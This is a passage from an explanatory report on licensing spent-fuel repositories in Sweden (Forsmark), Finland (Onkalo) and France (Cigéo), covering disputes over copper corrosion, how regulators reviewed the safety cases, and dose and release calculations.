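SKB-funded researchers at Uppsala University repeated the experiment with very pure copper for more than two years and found no sign of continuing corrosion, but no experiment has persuaded both supporters and opponents of the repository. According to nonuclear.se, a website critical of the project, independent methods eventually confirmed Hultquist's results abroad, and SKB had tried hard to prove him wrong.

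In 2011 SKB judged the scientific basis for the claim to be weak, but also calculated the consequences if it were true and found them negligible. The reaction slows as hydrogen builds up around the copper, and can then continue only as fast as the hydrogen escapes, which is very slowly in tight clay. This is a stronger reply than the dispute about vessels because it does not depend on who is right about the chemistry. It still depends on the clay and on the highest hydrogen pressure at which the reaction can run, a figure that comes from the disputed experiments.

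Tests in clay have produced a related argument. In the LOT experiment, in SKB's underground laboratory at Äspö, heated copper tubes sit in bentonite in the rock. When SKB retrieved a package in 2006, after five years, the corrosion was unexpectedly high, according to MKG's *Translation into English of the Swedish Environmental Court's opinion*. MKG, the Swedish NGO Office for Nuclear Waste Review, opposes the licence. MKG also cites pits in copper from FEBEX, an 18-year field test. SKB attributes the damage to oxygen, and MKG answers that copper and clay use up their oxygen within weeks or months.

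Comparing packages retrieved after different lengths of time can decide between these explanations. A single retrieval cannot, because the same depth of corrosion could come from a short attack that ended or a slow one that continues. If trapped oxygen caused the corrosion, the copper should look much the same after twenty years as after five, and if water caused it, the damage should have grown. MKG had therefore long demanded that SKB dig up the remaining packages. SKB retrieved two of them in 2019 and concluded that trapped oxygen could explain their corrosion, but MKG disputed this too.

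### Two opinions on one day

The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) had spent almost seven years on the application. It engaged about 30 outside experts or organisations for long-term safety alone, according to Strömberg and Dverstorp's *SSM's Evaluation of the Long-Term Safety of the Proposed Repository* (2014). One of them, the consultancy TerraSalus, concluded in SSM's *Initial review of SR-Site main report* (2012) that SKB's method included all the expected steps. The Nuclear Energy Agency had also reviewed the application and thought it well substantiated on the whole, according to SSM's *International peer review of repository application*.

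The regulator, the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM), concluded in its *Pronouncement on licence applications for permission to develop facilities for final management* (2018) that SKB had shown that KBS-3 "has the potential" to meet the requirements for long-term safety. It proposed that the government require SKB to get SSM's approval for a fuller safety report before construction, another before test operation and a third before routine operation. It also listed technical matters for SKB to work on in the meantime, and judged the company capable of producing the later reports.

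The Land and Environment Court (2018) had to apply the Environmental Code, Sweden's general environmental law, under which applicants must show that their activity is acceptable. After written submissions and hearings in three towns, it unanimously approved most of the application, including the site, the rock, the clay and the environmental impact assessment. Its objection concerned five processes that might weaken the canister:

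- General corrosion in oxygen-free water, the KTH claim.
- Pitting by sulphide, in which the attack concentrates in small spots and goes deeper there.
- Stress corrosion by sulphide, which opens cracks in metal under tension.
- Hydrogen embrittlement, in which hydrogen enters the copper and makes it less able to deform without breaking.
- The effect of the fuel's radiation on pitting, stress corrosion and embrittlement.

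The court also raised the "sauna effect" as a possible factor in pitting and stress corrosion. Before the clay is saturated, heat from the fuel evaporates water that seeps into a hole, leaving salt behind, possibly close to the copper.

SKB's supply argument does not rule out most of these processes. A limited supply of sulphide limits the volume of copper that corrodes, but a pit or crack can go deep while using up very little metal. In the worst hole with intact clay, SKB calculated 0.6 millimetres of corrosion, so a pit would have to go nearly 80 times deeper than that to pierce 47 millimetres of copper. SKB can reasonably call that far-fetched. But a crack can run through the wall with almost no loss of metal, so SKB has to argue that sulphide and tension never combine in the way a crack requires. Only experiments on how copper behaves can support that claim.

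### Why they came apart

The court took its standard from SSM's own regulation rather than setting a stricter limit, and both bodies placed the burden of proof on SKB. They differed over what SKB had to prove, and when. SSM required SKB to show that the design could meet the requirements and that the company could complete the demonstration later. The court required the evidence to be sufficient when the government decided whether to allow the project, and gave no credit for research that might follow.

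This fits each body's powers. SSM would review the safety case at least three more times and could refuse approval at each stage. If the government allowed the project, the case would return to the court only for the permit and its conditions. The court also noted that SSM had no right to apply to have a permit under the Environmental Code changed or withdrawn, and recommended that the government consider giving it that right.

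The court also applied a different standard of certainty. It wanted a full demonstration for the first 1,000 years and accepted that nobody could give one for 100,000 years or longer. It could tolerate uncertainties that were small in total, and it acknowledged that SKB had calculated a significant margin to the limit. But it found that SKB's analysis had left out four of the five uncertainties and included the fifth only to a limited extent, so the margin could not show that they were harmless. SKB would have to investigate them again, include any remaining uncertainty in the safety assessment, perhaps as a new scenario, and recalculate the result.

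One weakness in the court's reasoning is that it called the uncertainties significant without estimating how many canisters might fail because of them. The limit allows roughly nine to twenty failures even in the worst holes, so an unlikely crack in a single canister would hardly matter, while a fault common to all 6,000 would be decisive. The court's summary does not distinguish between these cases or discuss SKB's calculation that corrosion by pure water would be negligible even if it happened. A defender of the court could answer that SKB had the burden of proof and so had to supply such estimates.

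SSM's position has the opposite weakness, because a developed design is unlikely to fail a test of potential. A regulator that defers a doubt to the next stage will have to resolve it after the company has spent more money and the country has stopped looking at alternatives. MKG claims that SSM's main corrosion expert did not want to approve the application at that point, and that SSM concealed a wider disagreement among its staff. This is an opponent's account, and it goes too far in suggesting that SSM relied only on SKB's material, since SSM also engaged outside experts.

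SKB's managing director, Eva Halldén, conceded in *The Land and Environment Court's statement in the environmental licensing process* that the company had not fully answered the court's questions about the canister. Helene Åhsberg, who managed the licensing, explained in *Two statements on the spent fuel repository* that SKB had planned to produce the missing material for the next safety report and would now do it sooner. On that view, the disagreement was largely about timing.

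### What the records could settle

SKB had reason to keep careful records. It had organised its written reply to the regulator's review of SR-Can, the 2006 forerunner of SR-Site, partly under the headings of traceability, inconsistent handling of data and expert judgment. In SR-Site, every data set had a named supplier and a "customer", the assessment team, which had to check the data's quality before using them. The preface names the person responsible for each subject. After finding errors in the published report, SKB issued 25 corrected pages in October 2011, including the page with the sum of the corrosion depths, and marked each change with a line in the margin.

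The court collected the uncertainties raised anywhere in the case, including in the opponents' testimony, and checked whether SKB's analysis had already allowed for each one. Where it had not, the court asked whether the omission mattered. For the rock, it found omissions of minor significance and accepted them. An outsider can do this only if the safety case sets out which processes it includes and how. The court could thus narrow a dispute over a 900-page report to five processes in one component, and tell SKB what the next version had to contain.

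Unlike the reviewers at Yucca Mountain, who had lacked reasons for some of the numbers, the reviewers at Forsmark had the reasons and disagreed over whether the science supported them. An auditor could have reproduced every figure in SKB's corrosion table without learning whether sulphide makes pits in copper, because the calculations start from an assumed answer. The evidence that could change the reviewers' minds was in laboratories or, in the case of LOT, still in the rock.

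### From the split to the building site

The court and the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) were only advising the government. Karolina Skog, the environment and energy minister, said there would be no decision in 2018, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Diverging recommendations on Sweden's spent nuclear fuel repository* (2018). The municipality of Östhammar, where Forsmark lies, cancelled a referendum on the repository planned for March 2018. SSM's *Final repository for radioactive waste and spent nuclear fuel* records that in June the government invited SKB to supplement its application.

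SKB submitted its further work on the canister in 2019, and the government sent it out for comment. SSM continued to support the application. SKB's Johan Dasht complained in *Following referral procedure no obstacle to government decision on the final repository* that the process had stood still for far too long and that the government had to take its share of the responsibility.

The court had also made its approval depend on settling who is responsible for the repository in the long term. SKB could not show that it would have the means to act hundreds or thousands of years after closure, and Östhammar refused ultimate responsibility. Parliament changed the law in 2020 so that the state takes over as a last resort.

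On 27 January 2022 the government approved the repository under both laws. It had decided that the supplement met the canister condition, so the court that set the condition never ruled on whether SKB had fulfilled it. The case then went back to the court, which granted the permit and set the conditions for the work in October 2024. SKB could then begin preparing the site, according to World Nuclear News' *Environmental permit granted for Swedish repository*.

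The climate and environment minister, Romina Pourmokhtari, broke ground in early 2025. taz's *Schweden schwört auf Kupferkapseln* (2026) reported in April that construction was under way despite continuing doubts about the copper, and that some corrosion experts feared leaks after as little as 100 years. SKB plans to emplace the last canister around 2090.

The staged review that SSM relied on in 2018 is now under way. The safety report for the construction stage includes a new post-closure assessment, SKB's *Post-closure safety for the final repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark* (2022), which replaces SR-Site. SKB revised it in December 2025, almost eight years after the court asked for better evidence on the canister. Under the conditions SSM proposed, SSM must approve the construction-stage report before SKB can start building the repository itself.

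## Onkalo, Finland: the first operating licence for a spent-fuel repository

Finland uses the same copper canister and clay buffer as Sweden, and on 22 October 2026 its government licensed the Onkalo repository for operation. The applicant, Posiva, belongs to Teollisuuden Voima (TVO) and Fortum, the two companies that run Finland's nuclear power stations. The regulator, the Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK), reviewed Posiva's long-term safety case before construction and again before operation. In 2015 it accepted the case but gave Posiva a long list of weaknesses to correct before applying again, many of which concerned whether a reader could follow the argument.

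### From research tunnel to building site

The repository is on Olkiluoto, an island on Finland's west coast where TVO has three reactors. Parliament ratified the decision to go ahead there in May 2001. Posiva then dug an underground laboratory called Onkalo, Finnish for a small cave, that was planned to become part of the repository. STUK supervised the digging as if Onkalo were already a nuclear facility. This was sensible because careless blasting could have opened new paths for water through rock that would later have to contain the waste.

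Finnish law requires nuclear waste produced in the country to stay there. The government grants the licences, but it needs a favourable opinion from STUK first. Posiva applied for a construction licence in December 2012. STUK had let Posiva work from drafts of its new safety guides, but it was still changing them after the application arrived and published them only in 2013. It finished its assessment in February 2015, and the government granted the licence that November. STUK (2015) concluded that Posiva could build the facility to be safe.

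### What Posiva calculated

For at least several thousand years after closure, the yearly dose to the most exposed people, a hypothetical family or small village living off the land around the site, must stay below 0.1 millisieverts. This is about seven times the dose that corresponds to the Swedish risk limit. Analysts may assume that the climate and human habits stay the same, but they must allow for changes in land and sea level, because this coast is still rising after the last ice age. Posiva also calculated doses to wildlife, and the highest, in ducks, was far below any level thought to harm animals.

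For later periods the limits apply to releases instead of doses, so the result no longer depends on what somebody eats. STUK sets a maximum release rate into the living environment for each radioactive substance. Analysts divide each calculated release R by its own limit L, and the sum must stay below one:

R₁/L₁ + R₂/L₂ + R₃/L₃ + … < 1

A repository that released one substance at 30 per cent of its limit and another at 50 per cent would pass, with a sum of 0.8. Posiva calculated doses for the first 10,000 years and releases after that. The main results in its 2012 application were these:

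| Case | Result compared with the limit |
|---|---|
| Expected evolution and variants of it, releases after 10,000 years | About 10,000 times lower |
| Barriers that perform less well than intended | About 1,000 times lower |
| Iron insert of a canister corrodes quickly, from 15,000 years | About 10 times lower |
| Rock movement breaks a canister after 40,000 or 155,000 years | About 10 times lower |
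| Rock movement breaks a canister after 200 years | 3 millisieverts a year, 30 times higher, but below the limit once weighted by probability |
| Somebody sinks a well at the site | 0.004 millisieverts a year, 25 times lower |
| Somebody drills into a canister | 0.003 millisieverts a year, weighted by probability, about 33 times lower |

The smaller margins depend on conventions for calculating releases and doses. STUK's guide allows analysts to average releases over up to 1,000 years, and Posiva did so for the later rock movements. If all of such a release occurred within one century, the rate during that century would be ten times the average and would just reach the limit. The result for the early rock movement depends on a rule that lets analysts weight the dose from an unlikely event by its probability. A dose of 3 millisieverts gives an expected dose below 0.1 millisieverts if the chance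 of receiving it is less than one in thirty.

The margin of 10,000 comes from a scenario in which one canister has a manufacturing defect and all the other barriers work. If releases grew in proportion to the number of defective canisters, the same defect in all of the roughly 4,500 canisters Posiva then planned would bring total releases to about half the limit. This estimate is crude, because the canisters sit in different rock and a badly corroded one could leak much faster than one with a small flaw. Still, it suggests that the clay and rock provide much of the containment in Posiva's model.

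STUK also commissioned independent calculations, which showed no significant deviation from Posiva's results. Because these used Posiva's own calculation cases, they could reveal an error in working out a scenario but not whether Posiva had left a scenario out.

### What STUK could not follow

STUK's main objections concerned the steps before the calculation. Posiva had assigned safety functions to the barriers and set performance targets, which describe how a barrier must behave to fulfil its function. Most of these targets had no measurable or calculable criterion, whereas SKB had tied most of its safety functions at Forsmark to quantities such as how easily water passes through the clay. Posiva also did not clearly explain how it had arrived at its targets. STUK therefore found it difficult to judge whether they were well founded.

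The gap affected the choice of scenarios. If analysts know at what point a barrier stops working, they can work out what would follow if each barrier failed, alone or in combination with others. Otherwise they have to judge which failures are worth calculating. Posiva had concentrated on developments that could make canisters fail. STUK wanted it to examine more systematically what would happen if one or several targets were not met, and to pay more attention to poor workmanship in the clay and the other barriers. Posiva's method did not demonstrate that the scenarios covered every development that mattered to safety, so the margin of 10,000 applied only to the scenarios that Posiva had chosen to calculate.

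Other criticisms were about Posiva's documentation. Data compiled at different stages did not agree. Posiva's biosphere model met the requirements, but its documentation was not fully transparent. Some safety functions had no conceptual model, and Posiva did not always state its position clearly or justify its choices.

STUK nevertheless judged the case sufficient, repeatedly adding the words "at the construction licence stage". This is a defensible position, because nobody may place spent fuel underground under a construction licence. If the missing reasons turn out to be bad ones, the owners lose money and time, but no waste has to come back up. Sweden's regulator later made a similar judgement about Forsmark, where the court objected. STUK made deferral easier to defend by setting out what Posiva had to bring next time:

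- **Performance targets.** A criterion for each one, stating a measurable or assessable property that ensures the safety function.
- **Scenarios.** A clearer and more systematic method, with reasons for the selection and more attention to defects in the barriers.
- **Data.** One consistent set, which Posiva might achieve by "freezing" the data early enough.
- **Sensitivity analysis.** More scenarios, including the movement of radioactive atoms into and through the biosphere.
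- **Other waste.** The low- and intermediate-level waste from running the facility, included in the same analysis as the spent fuel.
- **Criticality.** Further work on how a canister's shape might change over time, and on the consequences if a nuclear chain reaction started inside it.
- **References and reasons.** Clear references, accessible source material, and conclusions stated with their rationale.

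STUK also attached checks to the construction. Before excavating the disposal tunnels, Posiva had to show that it could install the canister, clay and tunnel filling accurately. In the first of those tunnels, it then had to prove that its method for choosing suitable rock was reliable. STUK (2015) reviewed the long-term case separately and in more detail, and a section of the May 2021 oversight report (STUK, 2021) covers follow-up of the construction licence requirements.

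### Why freeze the data

The teams that write the reports in a safety case share inputs. Suppose geologists estimate that 1 litre of water a year flows past a certain canister, and the corrosion team uses that figure. Two years later, new measurements raise the estimate to 3 litres, and the team that calculates the movement of radioactive atoms uses the new figure. Each figure has a source, and an auditor who checked either report alone would find nothing wrong, but the final dose calculation would combine results based on two different flow rates for the same canister.

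Freezing means setting a date after which every team works from the same version of the data. Anyone who wants to change a value later has to find out which calculations used it and have them redone. The drawback is that new evidence has to wait for the next version unless it is important enough to reopen the work. The Nuclear Energy Agency's 1997 definition of traceability already includes recording which version of a data set an analyst used, and freezing also ensures that the versions match.

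### One probability in the drilling case

The drilling result in the table shows why the references matter. STUK's guide requires an applicant to consider someone drilling into a canister without knowing that the waste is there. Analysts may assume that this happens no earlier than 200 years after closure. Posiva calculated expected doses to the most exposed workers in six drilling cases, all 1,000 years after closure. The highest was about 3 × 10⁻³ millisieverts. STUK adds that the analysis used a probability of 10⁻⁷, but does not define that probability.

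If an expected dose is simply the probability multiplied by the dose when the event happens, a reader can work backwards:

dose = 3 × 10⁻³ mSv / 10⁻⁷ = 30,000 mSv = 30 Sv

A person who received 30 sieverts at once would die, since about 4 or 5 kill half of those exposed without treatment. Part of the dose might come more slowly, from inhaled dust, but the usual conversion from dose to risk fails either way. At 5 per cent per sievert, 30 sieverts would mean a 150 per cent chance of fatal cancer. Applying the same factor to the expected dose gives a risk of 1.5 in ten million, which is higher than the assumed chance of the drilling itself. The error is on the safe side because it overstates the risk, but it shows that an expected dose is a poor way to describe an event that is extremely unlikely and probably fatal.

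The 30-sievert figure also depends on what the one-in-ten-million chance refers to. If it is the yearly chance that somebody hits any canister in the repository, the division above is right. If it is the yearly chance of hitting one particular canister, the result depends on whether Posiva added it up over all 4,500 canisters. If Posiva did, the total chance would be 4.5 in 10,000 and the dose from a hit only about 7 millisieverts, roughly three years of natural background. If Posiva did not, the expected dose for the whole repository would be about 13.5 millisieverts, 135 times the limit.

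A rough check suggests that the figure is the chance of hitting any canister, not one particular canister. The top of a canister covers about 0.9 square metres, so all 4,500 together cover about 4,000 square metres. If the yearly chance of hitting any of them is one in ten million, and drillers choose their spots at random, they would drill eight or nine holes of that depth a year in the whole of Finland. If the same figure applied to one particular canister, they would drill nearly 40,000. The lethal dose is therefore the more believable reading, and nothing in STUK's review suggests that Posiva forgot to add anything up. But readers should be able to open the report behind the number and find the event it describes, the period it covers, the number of canisters and the source of the drilling rate.

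A reader would also need that report to judge the risk from drilling less than 1,000 years after closure. Posiva did not analyse drilling between 200 and 1,000 years after closure, radioactive material left around the drill site, or a borehole that stays open. About 1 per cent of the fuel's caesium-137, a strong source of penetrating radiation, remains after 200 years, and practically none after 1,000 years. The choice of 1,000 years therefore leaves out the centuries in which the fuel would be most dangerous to a drill crew. STUK did not require more work on this because it accepted that a hit was very unlikely. The expected dose would have to rise about 33 times to reach the limit. Whether an earlier hit could raise it that much depends on the dose calculation, which a reader would have to find in the same report as the probability.

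### The second application

Posiva applied for the operating licence on 30 December 2021, hoping to hold it from March 2024. STUK started its review in May 2022, once it considered the material sufficient. The public, organisations and other authorities could also comment that year, according to the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment (TEM, 2026).

The ministry had asked STUK for an opinion by the end of 2023. The ministry extended the deadline to the end of 2024, then to the end of 2025, and then to June 2026 "if it is possible to do so by then", as World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review* reported. STUK missed that deadline and gave its opinion on 4 August, about two years and seven months after the original date.

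STUK attributed much of the delay to Posiva. In its *Statement on the operating licence for a nuclear waste final disposal facility* (January 2025), STUK reported deficiencies and inconsistencies in Posiva's material and said it was still waiting for answers to several questions. Posiva had also made technical changes to the disposal system and had to update the related documents. Project manager Antti Tynkkynen said Posiva had to describe even the smallest change in detail so that STUK could assess its effect on long-term safety.

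A small design change can take a lot of work because the barriers depend on each other. Replacing one clay with another, for example, might change the swelling pressure on the canister, the rate at which water and sulphide get through, the clay's resistance to erosion by meltwater, and how strongly it holds escaped atoms. Each of these enters a different calculation. HeadTopics' *Finlandia* (2026) claims that Posiva replaced the clay in its original design and that this was one reason for the delay. HeadTopics is a news aggregator and gives no source for the claim, so it needs confirmation from Posiva or STUK.

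STUK was also worried that schedule pressures might lead Posiva to press on before it had fully taken plans or nuclear requirements into account, and it stepped up its supervision. Posiva, however, wrote in its annual report for 2025 that the review had "progressed fairly well" apart from small delays.

### The opinion and the licence

STUK found in August 2026 that the facility meets the requirements of the Nuclear Energy Act and Decree and that no radiation or nuclear safety issue prevented the granting of a licence. According to STUK's *Säteilyturvakeskus puoltaa käyttölupaa käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituslaitokselle* (2026), its staff and outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years supervising and assessing the project since 2000, equivalent to nine or ten people working full time.

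The government granted the licence on 22 October, as Posiva's *Historiallinen päätös* (2026) announced the same day. It runs until the end of 2070. The main terms, reported in World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026), are these:

- Posiva may dispose of up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in spent fuel from the Olkiluoto and Loviisa power stations, or about 3,300 canisters. The 2012 application had asked for 9,000 tonnes because it included a fourth Olkiluoto reactor that TVO never built.
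- It may handle up to 3,000 cubic metres of low- and intermediate-level waste and dispose of up to 1,500 of them. It may also take small amounts of other radioactive waste, for instance from hospitals and research institutions.
- It must submit a periodic safety assessment and an updated long-term safety case to STUK within ten years.
- It must specify and store the data sets essential to disposal, so that the State can use them after closure.

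At the planned maximum of 60 canisters a year, Posiva could place about 2,600 by the end of 2070. It expects disposal to continue until the 2120s, so it will need another licence for the rest. The State takes over responsibility for the fuel once the repository has closed. Until then, TVO and Fortum must make sure Posiva has the money it needs (Demokraatti, *Posivalle vihreää valoa*, 2026).

How useful the stored data will be depends on what Posiva counts as essential. A list of canisters with their contents and positions would be enough to find one. To recalculate the long-term safety case, the State would also need the model inputs, the code versions and the reasons for the choices. STUK found this material hard to follow in 2015, and by the 2120s nobody who made those choices will be alive to explain them.

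The licence did not allow Posiva to start disposal at once, because STUK still has to inspect the facility and confirm that it meets all the conditions for safe operation. In August, Posiva's chief executive, Ilkka Poikolainen, was aiming for readiness by the end of the year, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026). Posiva still had tests to finish then, especially underground. It gave no start date when the licence came, and had not begun disposal as of 23 October 2026.

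### What became of the 2015 demands

STUK published a full safety assessment with its August opinion. The accompanying announcement does not cover the 2015 list item by item, but together with the January 2025 statement and the licence conditions, it shows what happened to some of the demands.

| Demand in 2015 | Position in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Consistent data | In January 2025 STUK still reported inconsistencies in the material |
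| Low- and intermediate-level waste included in the safety analysis | Posiva must submit detailed plans for that part, and a long-term safety case based on them, before building it |
| A clear link between the performance of the barriers and the design | Posiva must update the long-term case within ten years to match the system it puts into use |
| Criteria for performance targets, better scenarios, accessible references | No separate finding in the announcement, but an overall finding that the application meets the legal requirements |

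STUK did not describe the inconsistencies of 2025, so they may not be the same kind as those of 2015. They may also have arisen because Posiva kept changing the system after it applied, which freezing is supposed to prevent. Either way, inconsistencies were still slowing the review ten years after STUK had identified the problem.

STUK seems to have partly postponed its demand for an analysis of the waste from running the facility. In 2015 it wanted a single analysis covering the entire disposal system by the time of the operating licence. Under the new condition, the detailed plans for that waste, and the safety case that relies on them, can wait until Posiva is ready to build the space for it. Posiva may well have supplied a preliminary analysis in the meantime. The amounts are small compared with the spent fuel, but the cement and other materials that usually come with such waste can change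 groundwater chemistry, which is why STUK wanted to see the combined effect.

In its condition on the long-term case, STUK wants the updated case to match the disposal system that Posiva actually puts into use. Therefore, either the case behind the licence did not fully describe that system, or STUK expected the system to change further. Some mismatch is unavoidable in a first facility, and Tynkkynen expects to learn from the early years how the plans and methods work in practice.

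### Objections to the decision

The best-documented scientific objection is the Swedish argument about copper, because Posiva uses the same kind of shell. If water or sulphide attacks copper in ways that the standard calculations leave out, both countries have the problem. Jaakko Leino, who heads STUK's department for nuclear waste, answered this kind of doubt in August by pointing out that safety does not depend on any single structure or material. Posiva's 2012 figures give him some support. With 3,300 canisters in place of 4,500, the crude sum for a small defect in every canister comes to about a third of the limit. But that sum assumes that the clay and the rock work as intended. With weaker barriers, the result in Posiva's table was only 1,000 times below the limit. If that result also came from a single defective canister, the total for 3,300 would be about three times the limit. STUK's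 summary does not give the number of canisters in those cases, so a critic would again have to find Posiva's own report.

The decision also rested on the judgement of one technical body, STUK, which wrote the detailed guides, reviewed both applications, commissioned the check calculations and will inspect the repository before operation starts. In Sweden, a court heard the opponents' experts in public and gave the government a separate opinion. Dagens PS's *Klartecken* notes that Finland and Sweden license their repositories on different principles, and that STUK forced Posiva to produce additional safety studies. Those studies are the best evidence against the suspicion that a small country's regulator would give way on a project more than 40 years in the making. STUK also let four deadlines pass and criticised the company in public. However, a firm regulator can still share an assumption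 with the applicant, especially when both have worked on the same design for decades. The Swedish court differed from the Swedish regulator on a question of this kind, how copper behaves.

A critic could also object to granting an operating licence before the long-term safety case has been updated to match the installed system. The gaps in 2015 were excused because no waste goes underground under a construction licence, and that reason no longer applies. If Posiva reached its full rate immediately, it could place 600 canisters, nearly a fifth of the total, before the updated case was due. In practice it will start later and more slowly, and STUK can demand corrections at any time. STUK has also found that the existing case meets the legal requirements, so the objection matters only if the differences between the case and the installed system could affect safety. An outsider could judge that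 from a list of the changes Posiva made after December 2021, with the effect of each on the calculated releases.

If the updated case revealed a serious problem, Posiva would have to bring canisters back up. In 2015, STUK considered this technically feasible with existing methods. Retrieval would be easiest before Posiva seals the tunnels, and it would be expensive after closure.

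## Cigéo, France: what the regulator approved and what the public asked

France plans to rely mainly on rock to contain its waste, whereas Sweden and Finland rely mainly on a copper canister. The French repository, Cigéo, would lie 500 metres down in a layer of claystone near the village of Bure, on the border between the departments of Meuse and Haute-Marne. In late 2025 the French nuclear safety authority found the safety case good enough for a decision on whether to authorise the repository. The following summer 3,166 people and organisations commented in a public inquiry, and those who took a side split almost evenly. Many of the commenters' questions, such as who could stop the project and whether the waste could be brought back up, were outside the scope of a safety case.

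### A repository that depends on its rock

Andra, the French waste agency, designed Cigéo, and the companies and research bodies that produce the waste will pay for it. The American Nuclear Society's *France's Cigéo repository receives satisfactory safety review* (2025) gives the planned volume as about 10,000 cubic metres of high-level waste, mostly glass from reprocessing spent fuel, and 73,000 cubic metres of long-lived intermediate-level waste. The claystone is about 160 million years old. Workers would push the high-level packages into narrow, steel-lined horizontal borings and stack the intermediate-level packages in wide concrete cells.

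Dissolved radioactive atoms could leave such a repository by diffusing through the clay, which takes a very long time, or by travelling along the tunnels and up the shafts. ASNR's *Avis n° 2025-AV-016* (2025), the regulator's main document on the case, reports that in Andra's calculations of the expected evolution, most of the radioactive elements leave overwhelmingly through the clay. The resulting doses stay below the French reference value of 0.25 millisieverts a year. At a risk of 5 per cent per sievert, that value corresponds to 0.00025 × 0.05, or 1.25 in 100,000 a year, slightly above the ceiling that the ICRP advises for less likely events. The French value is two and a half times the Finnish dose limit and about eighteen times the dose equivalent to the Swedish risk limit.

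Besides the expected evolution, Andra calculated "altered" scenarios, in which something plausible goes wrong, and "what-if" scenarios, which are barely credible and test how much the system can withstand. Scenarios with failed seals, failed high-level waste containers or a collapsed cell all gave doses comparable to those of the expected evolution. An early container failure therefore matters much less at Cigéo than it would at Forsmark.

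But a flaw in the clay would affect everything behind it. In 2010 a geophysical survey found structures in older rock beneath the northern part of the site, where Andra wants to put the high-level waste. Nobody has shown whether these structures have affected the claystone above. ASNR requires Andra to investigate before it digs the galleries leading to that area. It also wants a new version of the what-if scenario in which a crack runs right through the clay, this time through the high-level waste area. The new version must include even slow-moving elements such as plutonium.

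The tight claystone also lets hydrogen from corroding steel escape only very slowly. Under very pessimistic assumptions, Andra's model gives gas pressures close to the level that would fracture the whole layer. ASNR wants Andra to set a maximum gas pressure, with a margin, before it digs the first cells.

### From application to opinion

Andra applied for authorisation in January 2023, and the energy ministry asked the safety authority, then called ASN, to review the application. ASN divided the review into three parts: the basic data, safety during operation and safety after closure. For each part, technical experts wrote a report, which ASN published, and a standing group of outside specialists gave an opinion. According to World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves safety case for French repository*, ASN also consulted local committees and associations throughout.

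In January 2025, during the review, ASN merged with IRSN, the public institute that had done its technical assessments, to form ASNR. IRSN had written the first two expert reports as a separate institute, but a department of ASNR, the deciding authority, wrote the third, on safety after closure. The standing group still gave an outside view.

ASNR adopted its opinion on 25 November 2025 and published it in early December. It found that the case had reached an "overall maturity" that matched what it expects at this stage, and that none of the remaining gaps ruled out an authorisation. In its comments on the draft, Anccli (2025), the national association of local information committees, had asked what "overall maturity" meant and requested a plain-language note for the public. The closest thing to a definition is the legal test, which requires the preliminary safety report to be detailed enough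 to give reasonable assurance that the applicant will confirm the safety demonstration when it applies to start operating. Like the Swedish and Finnish regulators, ASNR thus judged whether Andra could complete the demonstration later.

Andra plans to start earthworks in 2028, dig the shafts and ramps from about 2035 and the first cells between 2040 and 2045, and receive the first waste around 2050. After the authorisation, the next approval the law requires is for receiving that first waste, more than twenty years later. ASNR therefore proposed intermediate hold points, which Andra could not pass without its agreement. It also wants an updated safety report within ten years of the decree. ASNR's deputy director general, Pierre Bois, called the opinion "not the end of the story", according to Nuclear Engineering International, and Andra's chief executive, Lydie Evrard, said it was not a blank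 cheque.

Two other expert bodies commented on Cigéo, but neither repeated ASNR's review. The national evaluation commission for waste research (CNE2) examined the science in the application and explicitly left the judgement on safety to ASNR in its *Rapport sur le dossier de demande d'autorisation de création* (2025). The Académie des technologies (2026) wants France to give priority to building the repository and cites ASNR's opinion as proof of how well Cigéo would contain the waste. Their support therefore adds little independent evidence on the safety calculations.

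### What ASNR left open

These are the main gaps and the dates by which ASNR expects Andra to fill them:

| Subject | What is missing | When |
|---|---|---|
| Steel in the high-level cells | Reliable corrosion rates, and a cement filling that does not speed up corrosion | Before digging the first cells, 2040 to 2045 |
| Explosion in the cells | Proof that Andra can control the gas inside them | Before digging begins, about 2035 |
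| Fire | Proof that the assumed fires are severe enough, better compartments, faster response underground | Surface building: before construction, about 2040. Tunnel lining: within ten years of the decree |
| Bituminous waste | Extreme scenarios based on how the drums really behave, and a plan for detecting and stopping overheating | Within ten years of the decree |
| Tunnel seals | Proof that they work | Trials from the start of construction, results in the report on the pilot phase, after 2050 |

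The corrosion problem comes from the cement-based material that Andra plans to put between the rock and the steel lining of the high-level cells. The first recipe made the steel corrode at significant rates. Andra is testing others, but ASNR found that this work had made little progress and that the data used to set the thickness of the metal were still very uncertain. After closure, the clay should compensate for a corroded container. But during the century or so of operation, the law requires that workers be able to pull packages out again, and corrosion could prevent that.

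Bituminous waste makes up 18 per cent of the packages. GAENA's *Les fûts d'enrobés bitumineux* (2026), a note by retired staff of the atomic research agency CEA, explains that the drums hold sludge from the chemical treatment of radioactive liquids, mixed with bitumen. Some of this sludge contains nitrate salts, so in principle the mixture can be as reactive as the one in the drum that burst at WIPP. Andra's main safeguard is to keep the surface of every package below 100 °C. ASNR accepted this for the reference scenarios. It did not accept the extreme scenarios, in which a drum starts to heat itself, because Andra had not shown that they covered the worst that could happen. None of this waste is due to go underground in the first years.

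The seals must stop water moving along the tunnels but let gas through, and these requirements conflict. Andra's designs are still preliminary, and ASNR will receive the results of its trials only after the first waste is underground. That order makes some sense because the final seals will not be needed until about 2150. But the design relies on the seals more than it had to, because Andra did not place the intermediate-level waste downstream of the shafts, where any slow flow of groundwater would carry escaping atoms away from the shafts.

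ASNR added that Andra had not compared different layouts on safety grounds, so nobody can say that this one is the best. Global Chance, a French group of independent experts critical of the nuclear industry, argues (2025) that local politicians insisted on involving both departments so that both would share the money, and that Andra designed the project on that basis. ASNR's finding does not confirm this account. To test it, readers would need a record of the alternatives Andra considered and why it rejected them.

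Most of the dates in the table are commitments by Andra. They will become legally binding only if the government authorises Cigéo and ASNR turns them into formal requirements. Associations and other bodies that ASNR consulted asked for regular public reports on whether Andra is meeting its commitments. Such reports would be the simplest way to let outsiders check.

### The public inquiry

French law requires a public inquiry before the government can authorise a nuclear installation. A five-member commission conducted the inquiry for Cigéo. The file was more than 10,000 pages long and included the opinions of ASNR and the national evaluation commission.

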